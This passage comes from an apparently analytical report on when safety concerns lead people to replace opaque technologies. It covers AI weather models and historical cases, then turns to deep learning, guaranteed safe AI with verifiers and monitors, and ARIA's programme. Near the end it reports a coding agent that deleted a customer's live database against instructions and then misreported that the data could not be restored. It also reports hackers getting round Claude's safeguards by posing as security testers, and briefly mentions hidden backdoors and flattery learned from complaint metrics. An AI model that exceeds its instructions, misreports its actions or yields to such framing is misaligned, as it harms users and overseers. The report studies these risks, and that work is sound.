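A physics-based weather forecast starts from an *analysis*, which is an estimate of the present state of the whole atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces one, by combining measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with its own latest short forecast. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the laws of motion, heat and moisture to each. For instance, the wind changes the temperature at a fixed point at the rate

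−(wind speed) × (change in temperature per metre downwind).

If the air gets 1°C colder with every 100 kilometres upwind, a wind of 10 metres per second lowers the temperature by 0.36°C an hour. The computer calculates all such effects for a few minutes ahead, updates every box and repeats.

Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than the model's grid boxes, so scientists approximate them and partly tune the approximations to observations. The models therefore don't rely on physics alone, but the basic physical laws apply even at temperatures nobody has yet recorded, which gives forecasters some reason to trust the models in new conditions. Small errors in the estimated starting conditions grow quickly, so ECMWF runs an *ensemble* of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 15 of them exceed 35°C, the chance of such heat is roughly 30 per cent.

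GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, contains none of these equations. Its developers trained a neural network on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2017. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. Running it 40 times, with each prediction fed back in as input, gives a ten-day forecast. Models of this kind produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor.

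GraphCast's developers reported that it beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on about 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in an independent comparison for 2020. GraphCast and the Chinese model Fuxi beat HRES on temperature over land at most lead times, and these two and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, beat it on wind speed.

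### Daily use since 2025

ECMWF put its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation on 25 February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. The US weather agency NOAA introduced learned models based on GraphCast in December 2025. Both agencies kept their physics-based models running, so the learned models have at most partly displaced them. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, December 2026) reported that ECMWF was also issuing experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

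Most learned weather models still depend on physics-based ones. They are trained on reconstructions of past weather such as ERA5, which scientists produce with a physics-based model, and they start each forecast from a physics-based analysis. ECMWF is trying to remove this dependence. Its prototype, AI-DOP, is trained only on observations and makes each forecast from the latest 30 hours of them. By November 2026 two versions were running every day, but they used only some of the available observations, and the data had gaps and delays. The prototype is not yet operational at ECMWF, but if it succeeds, forecasters could do without physics-based analyses.

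### Record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues also tested the learned models on weather outside their training data. They collected the cases in 2020 in which a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for the month, including 162,751 heat records. HRES forecast heat, cold and wind records better than every learned model at nearly all lead times. The learned models' temperature forecasts were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang said the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

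Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reached the opposite conclusion about heat in October. They argue that the earlier comparison was unfair because the two kinds of forecast are designed for different purposes. HRES predicts one physically possible course of the weather. Developers train models such as GraphCast to reduce the average squared error, which favours forecasts close to the mean of the possibilities.

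In an invented example, temperatures at some place vary around normal with a standard deviation of 5°C. A physics-based forecast varies by the same amount, and its correlation with the real temperature is 0.8. Multiplying each predicted departure from normal by 0.8 changes a forecast of 10°C above normal to 8°C above.

| Typical error (root mean square) | Original forecast | Multiplied by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
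| All days | 3.2°C | 3.0°C |
| Days 15°C above normal | 4.2°C | 5.9°C |

The adjusted forecast is better on average but worse in extreme heat, and it underestimates hot days more as they get hotter. Yet it contains the same information, since dividing by 0.8 recovers the original. The pattern of errors that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. But they also found that HRES was better at separating cases that broke records from those that did not, even when they varied the threshold for predicting a record. The smoothing in this example can't explain that, because it leaves the order of the days unchanged.

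For a fairer comparison, Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which they used both with and without a standard statistical correction. The forecasts were for temperatures over land in 2022. One of the study's measures was the *Brier score*, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the predicted probability of an event and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives a 30 per cent chance of a record scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it is not.

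| Measure | Physics-based | Physics-based, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error, three days ahead | Baseline | 14% lower | 17% lower | 25% lower |
| Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Baseline | 14% lower | 21% lower | 24% lower |
| Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble, up to five days ahead | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The last row shows that a simple correction can remove most of the physics-based ensemble's complete misses. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and the learned models still had better Brier scores.

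The result partly depends on what counts as the true temperature. ECMWF's operational analysis and ERA5 each contain more than 600,000 heat records for 2022 but agree on only 317,268. Judged against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble sometimes predicted records better than the learned ones. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. Against these, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records, where lower is better, was 10 per cent below the physics-based ensemble's at three days and 19 per cent below it at three and a half. This is fairly strong evidence that WeatherNext 2 was better at predicting record heat in 2022. Wessel and colleagues did not test wind, cold or rain, however, and ECMWF has since improved the resolution of its physics-based ensemble. In conference slides, Zhang and colleagues report that learned models predict the paths of tropical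 cyclones better than physics-based models do, but predict their strength less well.

### Why the outcomes differed

Forecasters can check AIFS's predictions against the weather that follows, because a forecast does not change the weather. A pneumonia prediction is meant to change a patient's treatment, which changes the outcome. Hospital records show what happened under the treatment doctors chose, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient at home. A good record can therefore justify trusting an opaque weather model in a way that it could not for an opaque pneumonia model trained on hospital records.

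Weather centres also took little risk in trying learned models, because they ran them alongside the physics-based models for many months before relying on them. A forecaster who distrusts one kind of model can still consult the other. The pneumonia researchers, by contrast, would have had to test their networks on patients who might die.

The pneumonia researchers gave up almost nothing by rejecting the neural network, because its advantage on their main data was too small to establish statistically. Forecasters who rejected learned models would lose a good deal of accuracy and need much more computing for each forecast. The pneumonia study shows that people will choose a readable model when it performs about as well, but it is poor evidence that they would sacrifice much performance for one.

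Daily scoring helps least with rare events. A model's scores on thousands of ordinary days are little guide to how it will handle heat that no station has ever measured, and days that hot become more common as the climate warms. ECMWF can still compare AIFS with its physics-based model on those days, and for now it has to keep that model anyway to produce the analyses that AIFS starts from.

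## What the cases share and where they differ

In the eight episodes, people sometimes replaced or rejected a technology for safety or reliability, but rarely completely or quickly. The return to paper ballots came closest to full replacement. Medicine and weather forecasting moved in opposite directions, so they have separate rows in the table.

| Case | What lost ground | What replaced it | Trigger | Who could compel the change | Years from warning to majority use | Displacement |
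|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | Adaptive control without a stability proof | Fixed gains; later, adaptive control with proofs | X-15 crash, 1967 | NASA and the Air Force, as buyers | Never dominant, so none | Partial, within a niche |
| Aircraft software | Some testing | Proofs of some properties | Cost and limits of testing | Aviation regulators | Not reached | Partial, after a reversal from cables to software |
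| Metal fatigue | Safe life and fail-safe design | Damage tolerance | Crashes, 1954–1977 | US Air Force, FAA | 5 (Air Force) and 24 (airliners), to a rule for new designs | Partial; nearly full for large airliners |
| Programming languages | C and C++ in new code | Rust | Memory-safety flaws | Nobody outside each company | 37 in new Android code; not reached elsewhere | Partial |
| Voting | Paperless machines | Paper ballots | Demonstrated flaws, without proven fraud | Governments, courts, US states | 2 in the Netherlands; about 20 to near-completion in the US | Nearly full |
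| Cryptography | RSA and elliptic curves | Mostly lattice schemes | Shor's theorem, 1994 | NIST, NSA, browser makers | 31 for key establishment on one large network; not reached for signatures | Partial so far |
| Nuclear reactors | Only the RBMK | Light water, in Russia | Accidents, 1979–2011 | Regulators, who could close plants but not order a different design | Not reached | Absent, except for the RBMK |
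| Pneumonia care | Neural networks, before anyone used them | A readable score | The asthma rule | The researchers | None | Absent; nothing in use to displace |
| Weather forecasting | Physics-based models, in some uses | Learned models | Accuracy and speed | Weather centres | Not reached | Reversed, in part |

How long a replacement took depends on where the count starts. For programming languages, it starts in 1988, when the Morris worm spread partly through a buffer overflow, and for cryptography, with Shor's 1994 result. Westerbaan's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* reports that most human traffic to Cloudflare's network was using post-quantum encryption by the end of October 2025. That was 31 years after Shor's result, ten years after the NSA announced its move, and only 14 months after NIST published its standards. Cloudflare had already switched the protection on for all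 its sites in 2022 (Cloudflare, 2026). The 31 years mostly reflect how long people took to act on Shor's result and build a replacement.

### How the candidate conditions fare

Metal fatigue fits the common view that industries change after a visible failure with a clear cause, but nuclear power, cryptography and paperless voting do not. Nuclear power had the most visible failures of all, yet light-water reactors remained dominant. In cryptography, the replacement began without any public break, and critics of paperless voting objected that a failure might be invisible. The effect of an accident depended on what people could blame. The nuclear accidents were blamed on a stuck valve, a Soviet design and a low sea wall, each of which could be fixed separately. The Air Force might also have treated the F-111 crash as an isolated fault if other aircraft had not been in trouble too.

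Replacements succeeded most often when they were ready and performed about as well as what they replaced. Damage tolerance used the same metals, paper ballots and scanners already existed, ML-KEM needs about as little computing time as the key exchange it replaces, and Rust needs no garbage collector. The pneumonia researchers could drop their neural networks because readable models were nearly as accurate. By contrast, utilities had no alternative reactor with a good commercial record, and forecasters who insisted on physics would have given up accuracy. Ada is the main counterexample. Its compilers eventually improved, but by then programmers and toolmakers had settled on C.

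Part of this association may reflect reverse causation, because people who have decided to replace a technology will pay to make the replacement ready. NIST, for example, spent eight years on its competition before it had standards.

Theories that explained the failure existed in nearly every case, so their existence can't account for the different outcomes. Physicists understood decay heat, for example, but the industry kept light-water reactors. Some theories were more useful because people could act on them. Engineers could use Paris's law to set an inspection interval, and Shor's algorithm showed which cryptographic products would fail. By contrast, the proof that no practical test can establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate gave aviation regulators no better evidence to demand, and they went on certifying software.

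Gatekeepers who could refuse a product seem to have affected the speed of change more than its direction. The Dutch government ended machine voting in about two years, while American states, which had no common authority, took about twenty. But Rust spread without a gatekeeper, and Ada failed despite a law supporting it. Refusal works only if the buyer has an acceptable alternative. German officials could count votes by hand, whereas a utility denied a light-water reactor was more likely to build a coal plant than a sodium-cooled reactor. Some gatekeepers chose not to object to opacity at all. The FDA, for example, has authorized a long list of AI devices.

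Most of the successful changes were gradual. Programmers could write one new component in Rust, and Airbus could replace one set of unit tests with proofs, but nobody can convert a reactor piece by piece. The Dutch switched the whole country to hand counting at once, which was feasible because it required no new technology.

Gradual change can also stall halfway. In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a million public web addresses between July 2025 and March 2026. One hybrid scheme dominated encryption, but the methods websites use to prove their identity lagged behind. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that by December 2026, 73 per cent of human connections to Cloudflare had post-quantum key establishment but still relied on the old kind of certificate. That month Cloudflare moved its deadline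 for completing the whole change from 2029 to 2027, because AI-accelerated research had made the work more urgent.

The last condition is a specification that people can write down. Every case where an analyzable technology gained much ground met this condition, always with a narrow specification. Rust's rules cover memory, software independence covers undetectable changes to a result, and damage tolerance covers the growth of an assumed crack. Nobody had to specify everything an aircraft, an election or a program should do. This matters because a system can meet requirements that are wrong, as MCAS did in aircraft software. For reactors, a narrow specification was not enough. EBR-II met one that is easy to write down, "The fuel must survive a loss of power to the pumps", but its design did not gain much ground.

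### Old technologies that people kept

Often people kept the technology they distrusted and learned to analyse it. Adaptive control is the clearest example. It returned to aviation after theorists had proved stability and then robustness. Annaswamy and Fradkov list its use on two systems that carry no pilot: JDAM, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, and the X-36, an experimental tailless aircraft.

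The proofs made adaptive control only partly analyzable. They assume designers know certain facts about the machine, such as how many variables describe it and in which direction the control pushes. They typically guarantee that errors stay within bounds, but not that the controller finds the right settings. If the controller's commands vary too little, it can arrive at the wrong settings and still perform well for a long time. A disturbance may then make the settings drift until the system briefly becomes unstable and produces a burst of large errors, which makes the settings readjust. Annaswamy and Fradkov suggest that industry has adopted adaptive control more slowly than model-predictive control because few tasks need retuning in real time and because adaptive control is complex to implement.

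In other cases people confined the old technology. The HACMS researchers put the helicopter's camera software in a compartment from which it could not reach the flight controls. Aircraft makers still use safe life for landing gear, where inspectors can't count on finding a dangerous crack. *Old technology responses to new technology threats* (Adner and Snow, 2010) describes something similar in ordinary markets, where some firms improve the old technology to compete with the new one, while others retreat to customers whom the old one still suits. Safe life's survival in landing gear looks like such a retreat, except that engineers and regulators decide where it is used, based on what inspectors can find rather than what customers prefer.

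### Checking results instead of machines

Voting is unusual among these cases because officials gained assurance about the results without understanding the machines any better. They could audit the paper records and correct a wrong result before anyone took office.

Weather forecasters also check results, but their checks give weaker protection. By the time forecasters score a prediction, people have already acted on it, so the score only helps them decide how far to trust the next one. Flight control software acts too quickly for an audit, and the pneumonia researchers could not score predictions fairly because treatment had altered the outcomes in their records.

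### The sailing-ship effect

The *sailing-ship effect* occurs when a new rival prompts the makers of an old technology to improve it. It is named after the improvements in sailing ships as they competed with steamships in the nineteenth century. *Predicting one type of technological motion?* (Filatrella and De Liso, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show how the effect could work.

In the simplest version of their model, each firm's market share is its product's performance divided by the sum of both firms' performances. A monopolist already has every customer and spends nothing on research. Once a rival appears, better performance wins sales, so both firms invest. Spending an amount *R* raises performance *P* by

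*γR* e<sup>−*P*<sub>M</sub>/(*P*<sub>M</sub> − *P*)</sup>,

where *γ* measures how productive the research is and *P*<sub>M</sub> is the technology's physical limit. If the limit is 100, a given sum buys more than 40 times as much improvement at a performance of 20 as it does at 80. The old technology therefore improves for a while and then stalls. A new one with a higher limit typically still overtakes it, but later and at a higher level of performance.

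Historians and economists dispute whether the sailing-ship effect occurs, even in the case that gave it its name. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two supposed textbook cases, found the effect in neither, and concluded that it is probably rare if it exists. Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, found that sailing ships modernised before steamships became effective competitors, whereas the effect requires the competition to come first. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?*, reported new statistics that show the effect in the competition between sail and steam. Two of the three had built the model, so an independent analysis would be more persuasive.

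Evidence from cars is more favourable. In *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, Furr and Snow (2024) studied carburettor makers between 1979 and 1992. Those that improved the old device, combined it with features of the new technology or retreated to niches made better products, delayed the substitution and often survived. *The hybrid dilemma* (2025) also reports that makers of combustion engines both work harder to improve them and borrow components from electric cars. However, some of its evidence comes from a scenario with higher oil prices, which would be a reason to improve combustion engines even if electric cars didn't exist.

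Few of the safety retrofits in the eight episodes fit the definition. Owners of light-water reactors added pumps, generators and flood protection because of accidents and regulators' demands, when sodium-cooled and gas-cooled reactors were taking almost no sales from light-water designs. C++ fits best because Stroustrup pressed for safety rules after the NSA had recommended other languages. ECMWF has improved its physics-based ensemble since learned models arrived, but it runs both kinds of model and might have made those improvements anyway.

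A possible reason, based on the model, is that firms improve whatever customers can see and compare. Buyers can see a ship's speed, but a utility choosing a reactor cannot observe the difference between one meltdown in 20,000 years and one in 200,000. A safer technology puts little pressure on the incumbent unless somebody measures the difference, as Google did by counting vulnerabilities in Rust and C++ code.

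### The limits of eight cases

This report covers only cases in which safety or reliability was a plausible motive, so they overstate how often it matters. The cases also overlap. Three come from aviation, and Boeing's interest in crack growth, which led to damage tolerance, was a response to the Comet crashes.

Eight cases are too few to separate six conditions, which can combine in 64 ways. Suppose that none of the six had anything to do with displacement, and that each held independently in half of all industries. The chance that at least one of them would appear in all four of the cases that went furthest (fatigue, programming languages, voting and cryptography) is

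1 − (15/16)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 32%.

The good record of ready replacements could therefore be partly luck, although there is also an obvious reason why it should matter.

Hindsight makes the scoring even less reliable. In the late 1960s an expert panel rejected damage tolerance as unworkable, so someone filling in the table then might have written "not ready", though the method now looks like a replacement that was ready by the 1960s. Similarly, a post-quantum scheme counts as a good replacement only until somebody breaks it, as happened with SIKE.

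Motives were mixed too. Airbus wanted cheaper testing, Google's managers liked having fewer rollbacks, and Congress paid for much of the new voting equipment. Safety is easiest to isolate as a motive in the fatigue, voting and cryptography cases, where the new method offered users little else. Even there, nobody can say how much extra cost or lost performance people would have accepted, because they mostly faced little of either.

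The table's largest gap is that it doesn't count the opaque technologies nobody tried to replace. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, for example, even though nobody has fully explained how they work. Without that count, we can't use the table to estimate how often opacity leads to replacement.

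## Whether the same conditions hold for deep learning

At the end of 2026, deep learning meets some of the conditions that helped people replace other technologies. AI agents have caused documented harm, and the European Union can restrict or recall a model. But no rival performs nearly as well, and nobody has written a full specification of safe behaviour. A partial change is much further along than full replacement. In this approach, opaque models write proofs and programs, and a small checker that people understand accepts or rejects them.

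### Russell's case for replacement

In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk to AI safety researchers, Stuart Russell objected even to the phrase "making AI safe", because it suggests that developers deliver a finished system and other people then have to make it safe. He compared this to trying to make an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. He wants developers to build AI that is safe by design, as he thinks engineers do with aircraft and nuclear power stations.

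Russell was answering AI companies that say they can't comply with any law requiring high confidence in a system's safety. He replied that they had chosen a technology whose safety nobody can state with such confidence, and that this was their problem, not humanity's. To explain how an industry could choose badly, he told an invented history of aviation. After the Wright brothers' first flights, most investors passed over aeroplanes and paid breeders to produce larger and larger birds, until their wingspans reached 150 or 200 feet and they could carry passengers. The breeders asked the FAA to certify the birds, but it refused because in tests they ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. The breeders then lobbied Congress to remove the rules.

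Russell's story is persuasive about who should carry the burden of proof, but the history of the industries he admires gives his argument less support. The FAA certified fly-by-wire airliners although nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate for their software, and utilities kept light-water reactors even after EBR-II had survived the loss of its pumps. The FAA in the story also has an easier decision than an AI regulator, because a primitive aeroplane already exists and investors could return to it. Russell admitted that AI has no such substitute yet: "We are not ready to say, look, throw away your ChatGPT."

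What he would like to see is *well-founded AI*, which engineers would assemble from parts they understand, in ways they understand, so that they could analyse the whole. One of his examples is *probabilistic programming*. A programmer writes down how causes produce observations, and the software works backwards from an observation to its likely causes. Suppose a program assumes that 5 per cent of patients have flu, that 80 per cent of flu patients have a fever, and that 10 per cent of the others do. For a patient with a fever, it calculates the chance of flu as

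0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

A doctor who doubts the answer can examine each of the three assumptions.

Russell also proposed a narrower system, the *formal oracle*, which would only choose the next step in a mathematical proof. Every step on offer would be valid, so the oracle could not deceive anyone with an invalid proof. For other systems, he wants regulators to set *red lines*, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons, and to make developers prove that their systems will not cross them. Engineers could state the rules on copying and break-ins fairly precisely, because both concern operations on a computer. The rule on advising terrorists would be harder to state, because whether a paragraph about microbiology counts as such advice depends on its meaning and its reader.

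### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave these ideas a more detailed form. Russell was one of the colleagues. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right, or at least a calculated limit on the chance that it will not.

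Suppose an AI decides each day how much water to release from a reservoir. In the world model, tomorrow's level is today's level plus the inflow minus the release. The inflow can be anything from 0 to 30 centimetres a day, and the gates can release up to 40. The specification requires the level to stay between 100 and 500 centimetres. If the level is 480 and the AI proposes to release 5, the verifier considers the worst case,

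480 + 30 − 5 = 505,

and rejects the proposal. It accepts a release of 15, because the level will then end up between 465 and 495. A safe choice will also exist on every later day, since the gates can release more than the largest inflow and can close completely when the water is low.

The verifier doesn't need to know how the AI chose its number. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the AI at the core may remain uninterpretable, so their plan, guaranteed safe AI, doesn't require anyone to give up deep learning, whereas Russell's well-founded AI would displace it. Their plan puts an analyzable safeguard around an opaque system, much as HACMS did with the helicopter's camera software.

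If the world model is wrong, the guarantee is void. A storm that raised the reservoir by 60 centimetres could flood the valley after any number of correct proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor that compares the model with observations and hands control to a trustworthy backup if they disagree. They also give a formula for the remaining risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, the chance of staying within the specification is at least

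(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *ε* is one in a million, this is 99.9 per cent over 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent over a million. Keeping it at 99 per cent over a million steps requires an *ε* of about one in 100 million, and someone has to find evidence for that figure. Butler and Finelli's arithmetic about testing then applies to the world model instead of the software.

The paper ranks versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from opaque simulators trained on data to models that experts have fully audited or verified against the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete account of what people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. A strong guarantee requires at least a known limit on how much the verifier has left unchecked.

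Dalrymple and colleagues are hopeful partly because a model of the world can be simpler than an AI that acts well in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down how a strong neural network chooses its moves. People are much harder to model than chess pieces. They suggest that a world model could include everything a person might do, rather than predict what the person will do, and that the verifier could require safety in every case. That could work for a self-driving car near a pedestrian, because the pedestrian's speed is limited. It works badly for a chatbot, because a person might do almost anything after reading a sentence, so no sentence is safe in every case.

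### Objections from critics

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that systems such as probabilistic programs are no easier to understand than deep learning systems. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), he considers a textbook model in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can make a pavement wet and slippery. The labels on its variables make the model look clear, but the same equations could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which in turn affect a person's sleep and then the next day's work. Without the labels, finding out what a variable represents is the same problem as finding out what a neuron represents. Wentworth thinks labels can even mislead, because nobody has checked that a variable called "tree" reliably tracks trees.

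A reviewer of his article agreed with the point but found the title too strong. The reviewer argued that a probabilistic program with 5 unlabelled numbers is plainly easier to understand than a neural network that solves the same problem with 5,000, but that people could understand neither if the counts were a trillion and a quadrillion. On this view, size matters more than the kind of mathematics, and any system that could do what today's language models do would probably be very large.

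Wentworth's objection is also weaker for variables that people measure than for variables that a machine learns. In the pneumonia records, "age" tracked age because hospital staff had entered patients' ages, and Rudin recommends readable models for this kind of data. But even a measured variable can stop tracking what its label describes, as when a sensor broke on the 737 MAX and MCAS kept using the sensor's reading as the angle of the nose.

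Performance is a bigger obstacle. In the comments on evhub's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah, who pioneered research into how neural networks work, called deep learning a formidable competitor. He saw "a big gap in effectiveness" between it and models that people design from principles. Seven years later, no alternative holds a conversation or writes software as well as deep learning does. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes the idea of using AI to develop verified software, but thinks anyone who did this instead of building general-purpose AI would be uncompetitive. He adds that such software is no substitute for work on AI safety.

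Dalrymple and colleagues reply that verification may become cheap after a large initial expense. Developers must repeat tests for every new model, but they could reuse a specification and the tools for proving that a model meets it. That might reduce the cost of safety, but it doesn't help a rival technology that can't perform the tasks deep learning is used for.

Other critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions. Hatfield-Dodds complains that some proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy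 relies on assumptions about the world, which writing a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if accurate models of the world are possible. This is a good reason to think an accurate model can exist, but such a model might exist only in the weights of a neural network that nobody can audit.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsafe at any AUC* to focusing on the technology at all. They use disasters such as Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to argue that safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and machines, and that accidents can happen when every component works as specified. The 737 MAX supports their argument, since its software met its requirements. But changing one component can remove a particular danger from the whole system. Paper ballots made elections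 software-independent, whatever the incentives of the companies that built the scanners. Kroll and colleagues themselves prefer designing hazards out to controlling them, and think AI developers neglect this approach.

### Analysing neural networks instead

Dalrymple and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent from civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Better steel and stricter inspection must have helped too. People kept building bridges and learned to analyse them, as aircraft makers did with aluminium.

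Researchers in *interpretability* hope to do the same for neural networks. Olah imagined translating a network into code that people can read. According to a summary by one participant in the 2019 discussion, the code might be as long as the Linux kernel but would still be faithful to the network.

This has worked in small cases. *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned it into a Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Large models are much harder. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which a Claude model reached its answers, but judged that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

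Paris's law lets an engineer calculate when a crack will become dangerous in a part nobody has tested. Interpretability researchers can sometimes explain a model's answer afterward, which helps them find faults, but they can't yet predict how a large model will behave in untested conditions.

### How a British programme changed course

The British government has paid for research on guaranteed safe AI through a programme at its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the 2024 paper, was the programme's first director. He planned three tracks: mathematical tools for writing world models and proofs, specialised machine-learning systems to use them, and applications in areas such as supply chains. The programme was meant to show that AI could do valuable work behind a *gatekeeper*,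 a system that allows an AI's action only after verifying that it is safe. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only with a gatekeeper.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning track shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations. He expected ordinary commercial models to supply many of the abilities he needed, and thought he would probably choose none of the applicants. His successor, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to the tools.

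ARIA also dropped its second round of applications to physical systems and redirected that track towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems whose controls now run over the internet. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, as evidence that verified components can withstand attack.

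ARIA stopped before choosing a team to develop specialised systems fully, so it did not find that they worked badly. It judged that they weren't worth funding while general-purpose models were improving so fast. That was probably sensible, but decisions like it also lock in the dominant technology. Ammann also considers early international agreement about gatekeepers less likely than in 2024, so she no longer relies on it and aims to make society more resilient instead. The programme now relies on the kind of AI it set out to constrain. Ammann acknowledges this and says it is an open question whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

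### Incidents, theory, regulation and money

Documented incidents with AI agents go back at least to July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. Its messages then wrongly stated that he could not restore the data. Replit apologised and separated customers' test databases from their live ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers had got round its safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its detection.

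Both companies added safeguards and kept their models, as the nuclear industry did with its reactors. An investigator can blame any single incident on a missing permission check or a determined attacker. Repeated failures at several companies make such explanations harder to defend, but replacing deep learning would also require an alternative, like the one the Air Force had in fracture mechanics after the F-111 crash.

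The theoretical case against deep learning is less exact than Shor's theorem. Russell argues that a model trained to imitate people is likely to acquire human goals and pursue them for itself. This resembles a presumptive anomaly, but a company can't use it to predict which product will fail or when. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a more precise result, that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a model so that finding it without the trigger is as hard as solving a problem in cryptography. This limits what testing can show, but it doesn't identify better evidence for regulators to ask for.

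Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, require their makers to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. But the act doesn't require a proof of safety, so a company can comply even if its model is opaque. In this respect the act is closer to the FDA's policy on medical AI than to Russell's red lines. The Commission would also find it hard to refuse every opaque model, because Europeans would then lose general-purpose AI altogether.

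Investment also favours deep learning. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. That is about 5,000 times the total budget of Safeguarded AI. Russell puts the value of human-level AI at $15 quadrillion or more, and says that companies' incentive to pursue it grows as they get closer. Some of the investment would still be useful if the method changed, since data centres can run other programs and writing proofs also needs computing power. But chipmakers have designed their chips around the arithmetic of neural networks, and a generation of engineers has trained in building those networks.

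### The missing specification

In the earlier cases, analyzable technologies gained much ground only where they met a narrow specification. Nobody has a complete specification for general-purpose AI. In February 2025, specialists in machine learning, control and formal methods met in Philadelphia and tried, among other things, to define safety. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), concludes that there is no single concise definition and that the right one depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance.

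Dalrymple and colleagues use the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice to illustrate the difficulty. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the rule requires a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of an opaque network. They could also use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but a system strongly optimised to minimise complaints may learn to flatter people. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

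Narrow rules are still possible. A bank could require that an agent never send money without a person's approval, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They think some such rules may be feasible even if their larger plan fails. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed, states that current science does not cover all the risks. It recommends research on monitoring AI after release as well as on specification and verification.

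### Opaque authors and a small checker

People can sometimes check an opaque model's output without understanding how the model produced it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying, regardless of who or what produced the answer.

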